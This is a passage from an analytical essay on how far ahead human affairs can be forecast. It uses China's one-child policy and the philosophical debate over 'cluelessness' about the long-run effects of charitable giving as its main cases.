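Bernard then asked how much attention a sensible person should pay to a forecast that gets noisier with distance. He took the answer from a model by Duncan Webb. The person starts with a prior, a belief held before seeing any forecast, which in this case is that the action will most likely do nothing and could as easily do harm as good. Then a forecast arrives, made up of the true effect plus random error. The person should move from the prior towards the forecast, and should move less if the error is likely to be large. If everything follows a normal distribution, the share of the forecast to believe is

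weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance).

The prior variance measures how much true effects differ between actions, and the noise variance measures how far off forecasts tend to be.

Bernard took 0.054 for the prior variance, from the spread of effects in the trials, and let the noise variance grow by 0.0009 a year for ever. After 561 years the weight is

0.054 ÷ (0.054 + 0.0009 × 561) ≈ 0.10,

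so a forecast of 100 units of benefit in that year should count as about 10. After 6,168 years it should count as 1. Bernard calls these his best-case estimates and says that they are highly uncertain.

Rounder numbers make the pattern easier to see. If the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is t/10 after t years, the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + t/10).

| Years ahead | Noise variance | Weight on the forecast |
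|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.001% |

The far future can still matter at a weight of 0.001 per cent because it contains so many years. Suppose a forecast predicts one unit of benefit every year for a million years. Adding up the weights gives about 46 units for the first thousand years and about 69 for all the years after that. The model's weighting reduces the total from a million units to 115, and more than half of those come after the first thousand years.

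That result depends on the noise variance growing linearly. If the variance is t^1.5/10 instead, the first thousand years contribute about 10.6 units and all the years after that add only 0.6. So a small change in the exponent decides whether the distant future dominates the sum or hardly matters. When Bernard tried an exponent of 1.5 on his own figures, the weight fell to 10 per cent after 68 years; with an exponent of two thirds, it took 13,276 years. He had no evidence for choosing either, and said twenty years of data gave him little power to detect a curve.

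The prior matters just as much. Bernard kept its variance fixed, which amounts to assuming that actions differ as much in their effects on the year 5000 as on next year. If the spread of effects grows over time as fast as the noise does, the weight never falls. If most effects die away, the spread shrinks and the weight falls faster than he calculated. To choose between these assumptions, we would have to know how long effects last, which is a large part of what we wanted to learn from the forecast. Tarsney's model starts instead with how long an action can keep the world in a better state.

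### From twenty years to a million

Bernard's line is a poor guide to effects a million years away, because that is 50,000 times as long as his longest trial. What is being forecast also changes over time. In the trials, researchers measured the health and income of particular people. After a century those people are dead, and any remaining effect has to pass through their children, their neighbours or their country's institutions, none of which the early data describe. The forecast error could jump at that point, or the effect could vanish, in which case it would be very easy to forecast.

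Tetlock's results on borders and nuclear weapons don't settle whether anything about human affairs can be foreseen fifty years ahead. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* tested simple statistical models on ten economic variables in many countries and found some of the models reasonably well calibrated 10 and 25 years ahead. A well-calibrated model gives ranges that contain the true value about as often as the model's stated probabilities imply. Such a range may be too wide to guide a decision, but a planner who knows how wide it is can at least avoid relying on its midpoint.

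Population is among the most predictable things about a society. A 1980 forecast, which Muehlhauser quotes, had the world growing from 4.1 billion people in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, and the actual total was about 6.15 billion. The forecast was much easier to make because most of the people who would be alive in 2000 had already been born. Likewise, everyone who will be over 50 in fifty years' time is already alive. But nobody now living will be alive in two hundred years, and the population then will depend on how many children people decide to have in the meantime.

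## China's one-child policy: a century-long plan with power behind it

In late 1979 Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist, began sending officials his group's forecasts of China's population over the next hundred years. The group calculated that if women kept having three children each, China would have 4.26 billion people by 2080, more than four times its 1979 population. The Communist Party's leaders could act on this forecast because the state already had birth-control workers in every village and workplace. In 1980 they told nearly all couples to have only one child.

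### A forecast from a missile scientist

Song had trained in the Soviet Union and specialised in cybernetics, the theory of how to control machines and other systems. His patron, according to Science's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), was Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser. In 1975 Song visited a Dutch university and met the mathematician Geert Jan Olsder. They met again in Finland three years later, and Olsder told him about applying mathematical models to birth rates. That work was inspired by warnings that the world's resources were limited, the best known of which was *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome. According to a Wall Street Journal article that Wenxuecity (2024) reposted in Chinese, Olsder believes China would have adopted some population policy even if he and Song had never met, though perhaps later.

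A rough formula shows how three children per woman leads to billions of extra people. A population replaces itself if women have about 2.1 children each, and a generation lasts about 27 years. If women have f children each for a century, the population changes by a factor of about

(f ÷ 2.1)^(100 ÷ 27).

| Children per woman | Population after 100 years, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| 3.6 | 7.4 |
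| 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 0.06 |

Song's own multiple was a little higher than 3.7, mainly because China had so many young people who had yet to become parents.

*Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2018) traces the assumption of three children per woman to a 1975 survey. Better data later put that year's fertility rate at about 3.6. Song and a co-author wrote in 1985 that the difference had "no effect for population projection", but it doubles the formula's result.

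Holding the fertility rate constant was a worse mistake. It had fallen from nearly six births per woman in 1970 to below three by the end of the decade. During those years the government pressed people to marry late, wait four years between births and stop at two children in the cities or three in the countryside. Song correctly calculated what three children per woman would lead to, but nobody had good reason to expect women to keep having three each until 2080.

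According to *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015), the group also claimed that the best population for China in about 2080 was 700 million or less, and that only a fertility rate closer to one child per woman than to two would meet this target.

Historians differ on how much Song's work mattered. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child*, describes how a few leading aerospace engineers took over population policymaking between 1978 and 1980. Song "wowed" the key meetings with his computer projections, according to Marketplace's (2010) summary of her book. Whyte and colleagues draw on her research but point out that the leaders were already considering a one-child rule in 1978, because they wanted income per head to grow faster. Song's figures therefore probably did more to make the policy strict and urgent than to introduce the idea.

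The Party announced the policy in an open letter on 25 September 1980, promising that the rule could change in thirty years. The economist Tian, who drafted a report for the Party's meetings that year, says they meant it to last one generation, 25 years or at most 30. Officials enforced it brutally. In 1983 alone, doctors carried out 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, many of them under compulsion. The government soon let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl, but kept some form of the one-child rule until the end of 2015.

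### How the forecasts turned out

China had 983 million people at the end of 1980, according to official figures in Papers Past's *China's numbers*. Censuses counted 1,008 million in 1982 and 1,134 million in 1990. The government wanted the population to stay below 1.2 billion until 2000, but it passed that number in 1995. Guo (1997) explains in *新形势下对中国人口发展的思考* that the planners of the early 1980s had incomplete data and little experience of forecasting.

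China's 2020 census counted 1,410 million people. The population began to shrink in 2022 and stood at 1,405 million at the end of 2025, according to Zeale's *China's birthrate falls for fourth straight year, hitting record low* (2026). There were 7.92 million births that year. When the one-child rule ended, the projection for 2025 was 14.33 million births, according to Yi's *Can China reverse its demographic decline?* (2026). The fertility rate is now below one child per woman, according to Caixin Global's *China Can Afford the Ultimate Stimulus* (2026).

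The United Nations has also had trouble forecasting China's population, although its demographers revise their projections openly and often. In 2019 they expected the population to peak in 2031 or 2032, about ten years later than it did. Their 2015 projection for 2100 was 1,004 million, according to The Nanfang's *China's Population Could Drop By Half In Next 80 Years*. A later projection, reported in Scientific American, was 770 million, and the 2024 revision was about 630 million. Yi Fuxian, a persistent critic of the official numbers, predicts 330 million, according to Newsweek's *The end of China as a great power* (2024).

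If the 2024 revision is right, China's population will fall to Song's target of 700 million in the 2090s, only a decade or two late. Yet the government now pays parents 3,600 yuan a year (about $518) for each child under three to try to prevent this. Song's group badly misjudged where China's population was heading, but it may have been fairly close about how far a very low birth rate would reduce it. The group also misjudged whether people would welcome the smaller population.

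### Old people, missing girls and no way back

The ageing of the population was easy to foresee. If two only children marry and have one child, that child has four grandparents and no cousins. *From Decline of Fertility to Transition of Age Structure* (Qiao, 2001) quotes the open letter as saying that ageing "will not appear within this century". That was nearly true, since about 7 per cent of the population was 65 or over in 2000, but the letter did not consider the following decades, when ageing would cause problems. By 2024 the share aged 65 or over was 15.6 per cent, according to PKU BiMBA, and it will keep rising for decades as the large generations born before the 1980s grow old.

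The effect on the sex ratio was harder to foresee. Without interference, parents have about 105 boys for every 100 girls, but in China the number of boys reached roughly 120 in the early 2000s. Zeng (2005), in *论二孩晚育政策软着陆的必要性与可行性*, partly blames the rule that allowed a second child only after a girl, which then covered 52.9 per cent of the population. Parents who wanted a son had a strong reason to find out the sex of a fetus and abort a girl, and some abandoned or mistreated baby girls. The policy wasn't the only cause, because South Korea had about 116 boys for every 100 girls around 1990 without any legal limit on births. To predict the imbalance, a planner in 1980 would have had to foresee that ultrasound scanners, then rare in China, would let parents act on an old preference for sons when the new law limited their births.

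The planners had also assumed that they could reverse the policy. When the government loosened the limit and then abolished it, officials predicted a baby boom. But *China isn't having enough babies* (Wang and Cai, 2019) reports that births fell to 15.23 million in 2018, more than 11 per cent below the year before. A state can stop people from having children much more easily than it can get them to have more. Asialink's *China is dying out* says that women born after 2000 intend to have 1.48 children on average, and in most rich countries women end up with fewer than they intended.

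### How many people there would have been

Officials have long claimed that birth control prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues traced the number to a government study from the late 1990s, which fitted a straight line to China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998. The gap between that line and the actual birth rate amounted to 338 million births. Officials later rounded this up to 400 million and moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the much larger fall in fertility before it began.

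A straight line is a poor guide to what would have happened otherwise. Whyte and colleagues compared the line with the record of 16 countries whose birth rates in 1970 were similar to China's. By 1998 those countries averaged 22 births a year per thousand people, while the line implied 28 for China. At least 70 per cent of China's fall in fertility since 1970 happened before the one-child policy, under the coercive campaign of the 1970s. Whyte and colleagues attribute most of the later decline to rising incomes, schooling and the growth of cities.

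Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, used the same 16 countries and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He calculated how many people China would have had in 2015 if its fertility since 1970 had followed theirs, or that of Vietnam or India.

| Fertility as in | China's population in 2015 (millions) | More than in his estimate for China itself |
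|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 1,711 | 362 |
| The 16 countries | 1,869 | 520 |
| India | 2,289 | 940 |

He attributed about 400 million of the 520 million to the one-child policy and the rest to the campaign of the 1970s. He also argued that China was too poor for development to explain such low fertility. China's fertility rate fell to 1.5 when its income per head was $2,880 a year, while Taiwan's income per head was over $27,000 by the time its rate fell that far.

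To get 400 million for the one-child policy, though, Goodkind had to assume that fertility would have jumped without it. Wang and colleagues could reproduce his result only if the rate rose from 2.8 children per woman in 1979 to 4.6 in 1980. Goodkind put the 1980 rate at 4.0, according to Science's *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* (2017), and gave reasons for a rise, such as a lower marriage age and couples making up for births they had postponed. Fertility could plausibly have rebounded somewhat, but not by that much in one year. Thailand's fertility fell along much the same path as China's after the mid-1980s, without coercion.

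Goodkind's point about income still has some merit, and his critics haven't offered a full calculation of their own. He reports that they estimate the one-child policy prevented about 100 million births. Demographers with census data therefore still disagree by a factor of about four over how many births the policy prevented, which its planners needed to know in advance in 1980.

Goodkind projects that the gap will nearly double by 2060, largely because girls who were never born will not become mothers. After that, the population would stay smaller by the same proportion for as long as fertility was the same as it would have been without the policy. The policy's effect on population size can therefore last much longer than the policy itself, although nobody can say whether fertility would be the same in both cases.

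### Friedman on what planners can't know

Jeffrey Friedman, whose *Power without Knowledge* Assadi points to, would expect this kind of trouble. He argues that policymakers need to know how serious a problem is, what causes it, which measures would work and what harm those measures would do. All of this depends on how people will behave, and people respond to their situation as they interpret it. Their interpretations come from the ideas they happen to have encountered during their lives, which differ from person to person. A planner has encountered different ideas and can't know which ones will shape people's response to a new law.

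The expected baby boom never came, which fits this well. Officials thought the limit was preventing births that people wanted. But when young couples were allowed a second child, many thought about the cost of a flat and school fees, or had grown up believing that one child was normal.

The planners also relied on a forecast and rejected evidence about current fertility. The sociologist Guo Zhigang told Huanqiu that when a 1992 survey found a fertility rate below 1.6, everyone first assumed the survey was wrong. For nearly twenty years, he said, the birth-control authorities insisted that the rate was 1.8, while the census found 1.2 and other surveys found 1.3 or 1.4.

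But Friedman's argument proves less than it seems to if it rests only on people being different. Differences between people can cancel out. Suppose that eight million couples decide independently, and that a typical couple's number of children differs from the average by one. These differences would shift the national average by only about

1 ÷ √8,000,000 ≈ 0.0004 of a child.

Planners struggle when millions of people change their minds in the same direction. If the average family goes from 1.5 children to 1, births fall by a third, however many couples there are. So the ideas people share may hinder forecasting more than the ideas they differ on.

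Even shared changes are sometimes foreseeable. Fertility has fallen in almost every country where incomes, girls' schooling and child survival have improved, so a demographer in 1980 could have predicted the direction of China's fertility without knowing what particular couples thought. The exact level is much harder to predict because, as the Hoover Institution points out, demographers have no reliable method for forecasting fertility. This supports a limited version of Friedman's view, in which planners can know some things and have to find out which.

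In 1980 China's leaders also ignored knowledge they could have had. Liang Zhongtang, a Chinese scholar, proposed a limit of two children, with late marriage and long gaps between births. In 1985 John Bongaarts and Greenhalgh calculated that his plan could have kept the population below 1.2 billion in 2000. Friedman has an answer to this too. Somebody must decide which expert to believe, and a politician who can't follow the mathematics may well choose the missile scientist with the computer.

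### Popper on knowledge that doesn't exist yet

Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge. The growth of knowledge strongly affects human history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. This argument doesn't depend on how people interpret things.

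Song's target of 700 million is a good example of Popper's point. The best population for 2080 depends on how much food, water and energy people can produce by then, which depends on what they will have invented. China already feeds twice as many people as Song's group thought best, and feeds them far better than in 1980.

Popper himself said that his argument does not rule out every social prediction. An economist can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. The argument also allows judgments about what is likely. Because medicine has been improving for a long time, demographers expect people to live longer in 2060 than they do now, even though they can't name the medicines that will make the difference. They could be wrong, but the belief is reasonable.

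A forecast is less likely to survive over longer periods. Suppose that every decade brings a 10 per cent chance of a discovery that upsets a particular forecast. The forecast then has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 chance of lasting a century, and a 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003 chance of lasting a thousand years. I made up the 10 per cent, and nobody has a good way to estimate it for discoveries of a kind that no one has thought of. Popper's argument therefore seems to me weak against a cautious forecast for 2060 and very strong against a detailed plan for the year 12,000. It has less force against a forecast that discoveries are unlikely to upset, such as that an extinct species will stay extinct.

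### Hayek and the uses of rivalry

Perhaps nobody needs to know as much as a planner would. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of a tin shortage. The price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin or switch to something else, though hardly any of them know the cause. No planner could collect what all these firms know about their own needs, and much of it would be out of date by the time it arrived. In a 1968 lecture, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure", he added that competition is worth having because its results are unpredictable, just as a race is worth running because we don't know who will win.

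Hayek's point applies to policies as well as products. If China's provinces had been free to choose their own rules, people could have compared the results. The government did let a few places try looser rules, including a two-child limit in Yicheng County, Shanxi. Supporters of that limit said Yicheng's low fertility showed that the one-child rule was unnecessary. But later researchers found that the county's birth rate had been below the provincial average since the 1940s and that enforcement there was harsh too. If a hundred counties chosen at random had tried the two-child limit, Goodkind and his critics would disagree much less.

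However, competition favors whatever succeeds among rivals, which people may not value, as with the spread of farming. Childbearing in East Asia today may be a milder case. Suppose a good university has a hundred places and every family pays for private lessons to improve its child's chances. If they all spend the same amount, the same hundred children get in as would have without the lessons, and every family has less money for a second child, even if nobody intends this.

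South Korea has never had a one-child rule. According to Asialink, South Koreans intend to have 1.92 children on average but have about half that many. Private lessons are only one of several likely reasons, and survey answers may not reflect what people most want. Still, millions of free decisions have led to a birth rate that few South Koreans say they would choose.

A world government, one of Assadi's conditions for a chosen future, could stop races like this. But if it imposed the same rule on every country, there would be no countries without the rule, as Thailand and Vietnam were, to show what might have happened otherwise.

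## A gift to charity: whether good and harm can be told apart

Nobody knows exactly how many births China's one-child policy prevented, or whether the world is better without those people. Someone who pays to save one child's life faces the same two questions on a smaller scale, because the child will probably grow up and have children.

The Against Malaria Foundation, a British charity, buys insecticide-treated nets to protect people in sub-Saharan Africa from malaria. *Maximal cluelessness* (Andreas Mogensen, 2019) reports that a net costs about $4.50 to buy and deliver. It also cites GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar and estimated in 2018 that the foundation saved the life of a child under five for roughly every $4,500.

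That estimate counts the sixty or so extra years that the child gets to live. During those years, the child will delay strangers at a bus stop and marry someone who would have married somebody else. Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that a delay of even a few seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises an egg. So some of those strangers will conceive different children from the ones they would have had, and those children will in turn delay other strangers.

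These changes spread quickly. Suppose that each person who exists because of the donation changes who is born in only two cases in the next generation. The number doubles every time, and after 33 generations, or about 900 years, it comes to

2³³ ≈ 8.6 billion,

which is more than everyone now alive. Two is what a person manages just by having two children, so the true spread is probably much faster.

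Some of the people affected may themselves have large effects on others. Mogensen retells a priest's story about Johann Kühberger, who said that as a boy he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. If the story is true, a child did something plainly good, and millions of people died who might otherwise have lived.

### Whether the effects fade

G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that to call one act better than another, we have to assume the later effects won't reverse the balance of the earlier ones. He thought this assumption needed to be justified, and tentatively defended it on the grounds that, as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same whatever we did, so the effects of any one act end up as slight changes spread over a wide area. J. J. C. Smart was more confident, and in 1973 compared remote consequences to the furthest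 ripples from a stone dropped in a pond.

Greaves thinks this comparison is wrong. A ripple weakens as it spreads, but when one child is conceived in place of another, the difference is a whole life, and each of that person's children adds another. The differences multiply without getting smaller, so a tiny initial change grows, as it does in the orbits of the planets.

Perhaps the good effects and the bad ones cancel. Differences between eight million Chinese couples nearly cancel in a national average, after all. But a donor needs the total, and totals behave differently. Suppose that saving the girl is worth 1, and that it leads to a million later differences, each of them independently as likely to be worth +1 as −1. The average of the million will be very close to zero. Their total has a typical size of about

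0.8 × √1,000,000 = 800,

and is as likely to be negative as positive. Counting everything, the chance that the donation does more good than harm is then about 50.04 per cent.

### The dog on the beach

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this ignorance to argue against consequentialism, the view that consequences determine whether an act is right or wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) set out his argument. Acts that change who is born, and acts that help to cause such acts, normally have massive effects that nobody can trace. These include many of the most important things people do and a very large number of trivial ones. The foreseeable consequences are therefore "a drop in the ocean". Lenman concludes that consequentialists have almost nothing to guide them, and he prefers theories that judge people by their character and will.

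Greaves replies that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so Lenman's problem applies to all of them. A forum post named after Lenman's paper, *consequentialism and cluelessness*, adds a distinction between what matters and whether people can keep track of it. Someone may be unable to tell which act has better consequences even though the consequences are what matter.

In one of Lenman's examples, a D-Day commander has to land his troops on one of two French beaches. One beach is probably much better for defeating Hitler, but he can't tell which. The only difference he knows of is that landing on the first will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks this gives him an extremely weak reason, at best, to choose the other beach, because the dog's injury matters so little compared with the outcome of the war.

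The economist Tyler Cowen, in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), replaces the dog with a hundred civilians. Their deaths would not affect the outcome of the war either, yet the commander should obviously land where he won't kill them. Cowen explains the two reactions with his Principle of Roughness. If we think Beethoven and Mozart are about equally good, discovering one more two-minute piano piece by Beethoven won't change our minds, but discovering fifty more symphonies as good as his Ninth probably would. He concludes that uncertainty about the future weakens the case for small benefits but does not defeat the case for large ones, so we should still stop a terrorist from exploding a nuclear bomb in Manhattan.

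A donor can't tell from this whether saving one child is more like sparing the dog or sparing the civilians. Cowen counts progress against poverty as a large benefit, and says lifting a billion people out of poverty one at a time is worth as much as doing it all at once. But he also says someone facing a single choice in isolation should give more weight to large benefits than to small ones.

His explanation is also weak because, compared with the whole future, a hundred lives hardly stand out any more than a dog's leg does. If the commander should still spare the civilians, a better explanation is that he is equally ignorant about both beaches. His ignorance then gives him no reason to prefer either beach, so the harm to the civilians decides the matter. By the same reasoning, the harm to the dog should also be enough to decide it.

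### Unknown effects that match

Greaves defends this kind of reasoning, and calls the cases where it works "simple cluelessness". Giving to the malaria charity could lead, through a long chain of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but not giving could lead to the dictator through an exactly matching chain. A sensible donor finds the two equally likely, so they don't change the expected value of giving. In the case of the million later differences, the donation is barely more likely to do good than harm, but its expected value is exactly 1, the value of saving the girl.

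Lenman rejects this because it relies on the Principle of Indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when they have no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can lead to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book of a single colour from a shelf. The chance that it is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are ten colours including red.

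Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks some narrower version must be true. If we know only that someone is about to toss a coin, we should give heads a credence of a half. Doctors rely on similar assumptions when they use a medical trial to estimate how likely a drug is to help. She admits that nobody knows exactly how to state the narrower principle. Still, the two stories about the dictator differ only in which choice they begin with, so it seems safe to treat them alike.

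### Reasons on both sides

The donation also has later effects that people have some reason to expect. In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, people have some reasons to think that the later effects of one act will tend to be much better than those of the alternative, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. A discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Whole acts are certainly hard to sort into the two kinds, since almost any real donation has effects of both.

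Population is the clearest example. A girl who survives adds one person to the population, and later perhaps her children. But parents who expect their children to live tend to have fewer of them, and the Gates Foundation holds that saving children now makes the population smaller. Many of the studies Mogensen cites find that a fall in births offsets the lives saved, while others find that it offsets only some. The studies use different methods with different faults, so their results are hard to combine.

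Even if researchers agreed about the size of the population, they would still have to ask whether more people would be good. A growing population destroys wild habitats and can make it harder for the poorest countries to escape poverty. But larger populations have tended to invent more, and some philosophers also think it is good in itself for more people to live worthwhile lives.

A gift's political and economic effects also give conflicting reasons for and against it. Emily Clough argued in 2015 that when foreign donors pay for health services, governments may do less to provide good ones and citizens may do less to demand them. If she is right, giving away nets could leave a country with worse hospitals. Healthier children may also make a country richer, though the evidence is mixed. Economic growth can speed up useful inventions, but it can also damage the environment.

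Any of these effects could outweigh the girl's life. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By that estimate, a donation that raised the risk by one part in ten thousand trillion would do enough expected harm to cancel the good of saving one life. Nobody can measure so small a change, or even tell whether the donation would raise or lower the risk.

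Cowen's reply to Lenman doesn't work well here. He points out that people usually know at least a little about the larger effects of what they do. If one beach would be better in a windstorm, and the commander has no other information, he should land there even though a storm is unlikely. But the commander has one small reason and nothing against it, whereas the donor has many conflicting reasons. The donor's reasons don't come in matching pairs, as the stories about the dictator do.

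### A range of probabilities

Greaves admits that it may be right simply to choose a probability for each possibility and act on it. She also explores an alternative in which people have imprecise credences, meaning that they hold a set of probability assignments rather than just one. The set contains every assignment that the evidence leaves equally reasonable.

Suppose that saving the girl is a sure gain of 10. Suppose too that the donation enlarges the population, and that the long-run effects of this are worth +2,000 if more people turn out to be a good thing and −2,000 if they turn out to be a bad one. If p is the probability that more people are good, the expected long-run value is

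2,000p − 2,000(1 − p) = 4,000p − 2,000.

If the evidence is consistent with any p from 0.25 to 0.8, this value lies anywhere from −1,000 to +1,200. Adding the sure gain gives a total between −990 and +1,210, so the donor still can't say whether giving is better than not giving. The sure gain would have to exceed 1,000 for giving to be better at every p in that range. At its actual size, it only lowers the break-even value of p from 0.5 to 0.4975.

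The figures from −990 to +1,210 are expected values, not possible outcomes. In the case of the million later differences, the outcomes varied enormously, but the expected value was exactly 1. Here the donor has no one expected value to act on.

According to a rule called maximality, people should prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in their set. A donor who follows the rule prefers neither giving nor keeping the money. This is different from thinking them equally good, because then a bonus of one unit would be enough to settle the choice. Here the bonus would only move the range to between −989 and +1,211, and the donor would still have no preference, as with the extra piano piece by Beethoven.

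Maximality has an awkward result, which the philosopher Adam Elga pointed out in 2010. Suppose that your credence in some event runs from 0.1 to 0.9, and that you know you will get two offers, one straight after the other. The first bet pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs you $10 if it does. The second pays $15 if it does happen and costs you $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But the expected values are

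first bet: 15 − 25p
second bet: 25p − 10,

and each is negative for some of the permitted values of p. Maximality therefore allows you to refuse both bets, one after the other, and so turn down $5 for nothing.

Mogensen accepts that this counts against the rule, but he also finds problems with the alternatives. One alternative, judging every act by its lowest expected value, makes people behave as though the worst estimate were always correct. He claims only that nobody can yet rule out maximality.

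Greaves also asks why decisions like this feel so uncomfortable. A donkey halfway between two equal piles of hay should just pick one. If giving and not giving are both permissible, the donor should be no more troubled than the donkey. She tentatively suggests that in cases like the donor's, there is no definite fact about whether an act is permissible. But she notes that decisions about jobs, children and taxes have the same structure, and most people make them without much distress. So either worried donors are overreacting, or she has not found the source of their worry.

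### Nets, or a day with Batman

Mogensen uses maximality to compare two charities. In 2013 the Make-A-Wish Foundation arranged for Miles Scott, a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia, to fight crime in San Francisco beside an actor dressed as Batman while thousands of people cheered. The day cost the city about $105,000, which two philanthropists paid. By GiveWell's 2018 estimate, the same money spent on malaria nets would have saved about 23 children.

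The philosopher Peter Singer says that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, know that saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen answers that this holds only if everything else is equal. Almost all the difference in expected value between the two charities comes from their long-run effects, about which the evidence is very poor. He thinks that at least one reasonable assignment of probabilities puts Make-A-Wish ahead. If so, a donor who follows maximality and cares only about the overall good need not prefer the nets to Make-A-Wish, or the reverse.

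Mogensen can't prove that reasonable credences spread so widely, and says he relies largely on intuition. A third option may also weaken the case for Make-A-Wish. Someone who thinks bed nets do harm by adding to the population should presumably support family planning before Make-A-Wish. A stricter rule permits an act only if it is best on at least one assignment of probabilities, and Make-A-Wish might fail that test. But Mogensen doubts that anyone can identify a family planning programme whose good and bad effects are known well enough.

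In his view, switching to charities that aim directly at the far future doesn't help, since nobody can observe whether they succeed. He is still inclined to believe the usual rankings are correct, but he doesn't know how to defend them without pretending to know more than anyone does.

### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

The donor could at least list the considerations about population and politics. In a series of essays from 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that the outcomes missing from the list make matters much worse. He calls the problem unawareness, meaning that people have not thought of some possible outcomes, or can't properly grasp them. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, breaks the argument down, and Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, list its premises. In plainer words they are:

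1. To be justified in preferring one act to another for the good of all, we need reason to expect that its total consequences are better. It isn't enough that the act seems good by some rule of thumb.
2. We shouldn't represent how good acts are by exact expected values.
3. We also shouldn't always force ourselves to make a best guess about which act is better, especially if we understand their consequences only coarsely.
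4. When we build explicit models of an act's consequences for the whole cosmos, our understanding is too coarse to compare acts.
5. The same is true when we reason informally.

DiGiovanni concludes that concern for the good of all gives us no reason to prefer any act over another. People may still have other reasons, such as promises or love for their own children.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum illustrates the claim about coarse understanding with Lola, a donor deciding whether to support a campaign for large-scale solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away. Even if she knew exactly how her gift would affect the climate for ever, she would not know whether giving was good. That would also depend on how the campaign affected wars over resources, the resilience of ecosystems and the technologies people become stuck with, and probably on possibilities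 nobody has thought of. The essay's term for this is determinative unawareness, because the outcomes she is unaware of determine whether giving is good or bad.

Lola can't assume that the unknown benefits and harms balance. New technologies have often done harm that nobody expected, which is a reason to think the unknown effects are bad. But people may also notice reasons against acting more easily than reasons for it, in which case the effects she has missed are more likely to be good. These two reasons are not symmetrical, so she is back in complex cluelessness, this time about effects she can't name.

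In their 2025 defence of longtermism, Greaves and William MacAskill offer two replies to the problem of unawareness. One is that everybody uses coarse models. Leaving out a distinction that would have changed the decision is like lacking a fact that would have changed it, and people who lack facts can still decide rationally. The forum essay answers that this doesn't help if the missing possibilities are the ones that matter most. That answer isn't enough on its own, because a gambler can bet rationally on a coin toss even though he lacks the one fact that decides whether he wins. But the gambler knows the odds, and Lola has nothing like them for outcomes she hasn't thought of.

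Their other reply is to add a catch-all state to the calculation, meaning "something I haven't thought of", and to give it a probability and a value. Suppose that Lola puts a probability of 0.9 on the outcomes she knows about, which are worth 50 on average, and 0.1 on the catch-all, which is worth v. The expected value of giving is

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × v = 45 + 0.1v.

She should give if v is greater than −450 and refuse if it is less. The calculation is sound, but she still has to find out what v is.

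In some fields she could estimate it from experience. A company that has launched a hundred drugs knows roughly how often unexpected side effects occur and how bad they tend to be. Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed in 2013 that decision-makers learn from past surprises in this way. But nobody has a record of how deliberate attempts to improve the distant future turned out. Greaves and MacAskill themselves imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help future generations. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and would probably not have thought of hastening the scientific revolution.

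The engineers at Yucca Mountain faced a smaller version of the same problem. They too could overlook a process, but they only had to consider how radiation might escape from one mountain, while impartial altruists have to consider everything that anyone might value.

Readers have objected most strongly to the claim that people shouldn't always go by their best guess. A commenter called Arepo argued under Tremlett and Aldred's announcement that exact probabilities have served people well in short-term decisions, and that there is no principled way to separate the short term from the long term. Arepo would treat complete unknowns as having an expected value of zero. DiGiovanni replied that someone who picks one precise number from many equally reasonable ones has no reason for the choice, and that the lack of an alternative isn't a reason.

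Arepo seems right that there is no sharp line between the short term and the long term, and DiGiovanni's argument would be clearer if he could say where understanding becomes too coarse for a best guess. But the good record of exact probabilities comes from questions whose answers forecasters eventually learned, and even Tetlock's longest test took only 25 years.

### The competition of 2026

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum announced a competition for essays that challenged DiGiovanni's argument or showed how altruists could live with it. Macroscopic Ventures, a funder, offered $5,000 in ordinary prizes and up to $50,000 more for a decisive objection or an original solution. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition received 76 entries.

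The essay judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton of Macroscopic Ventures, and DiGiovanni himself. Clifton had worked with DiGiovanni on related questions. When a reader objected that this might distort the judging, an organiser agreed that it was not ideal and said that attempts to recruit other experts had failed.

The judges withheld the $50,000 because the essays, though some were promising, had not significantly changed their minds. Their decision is weak evidence for the argument, since one of the three judges had written it, but their reasons are more informative.

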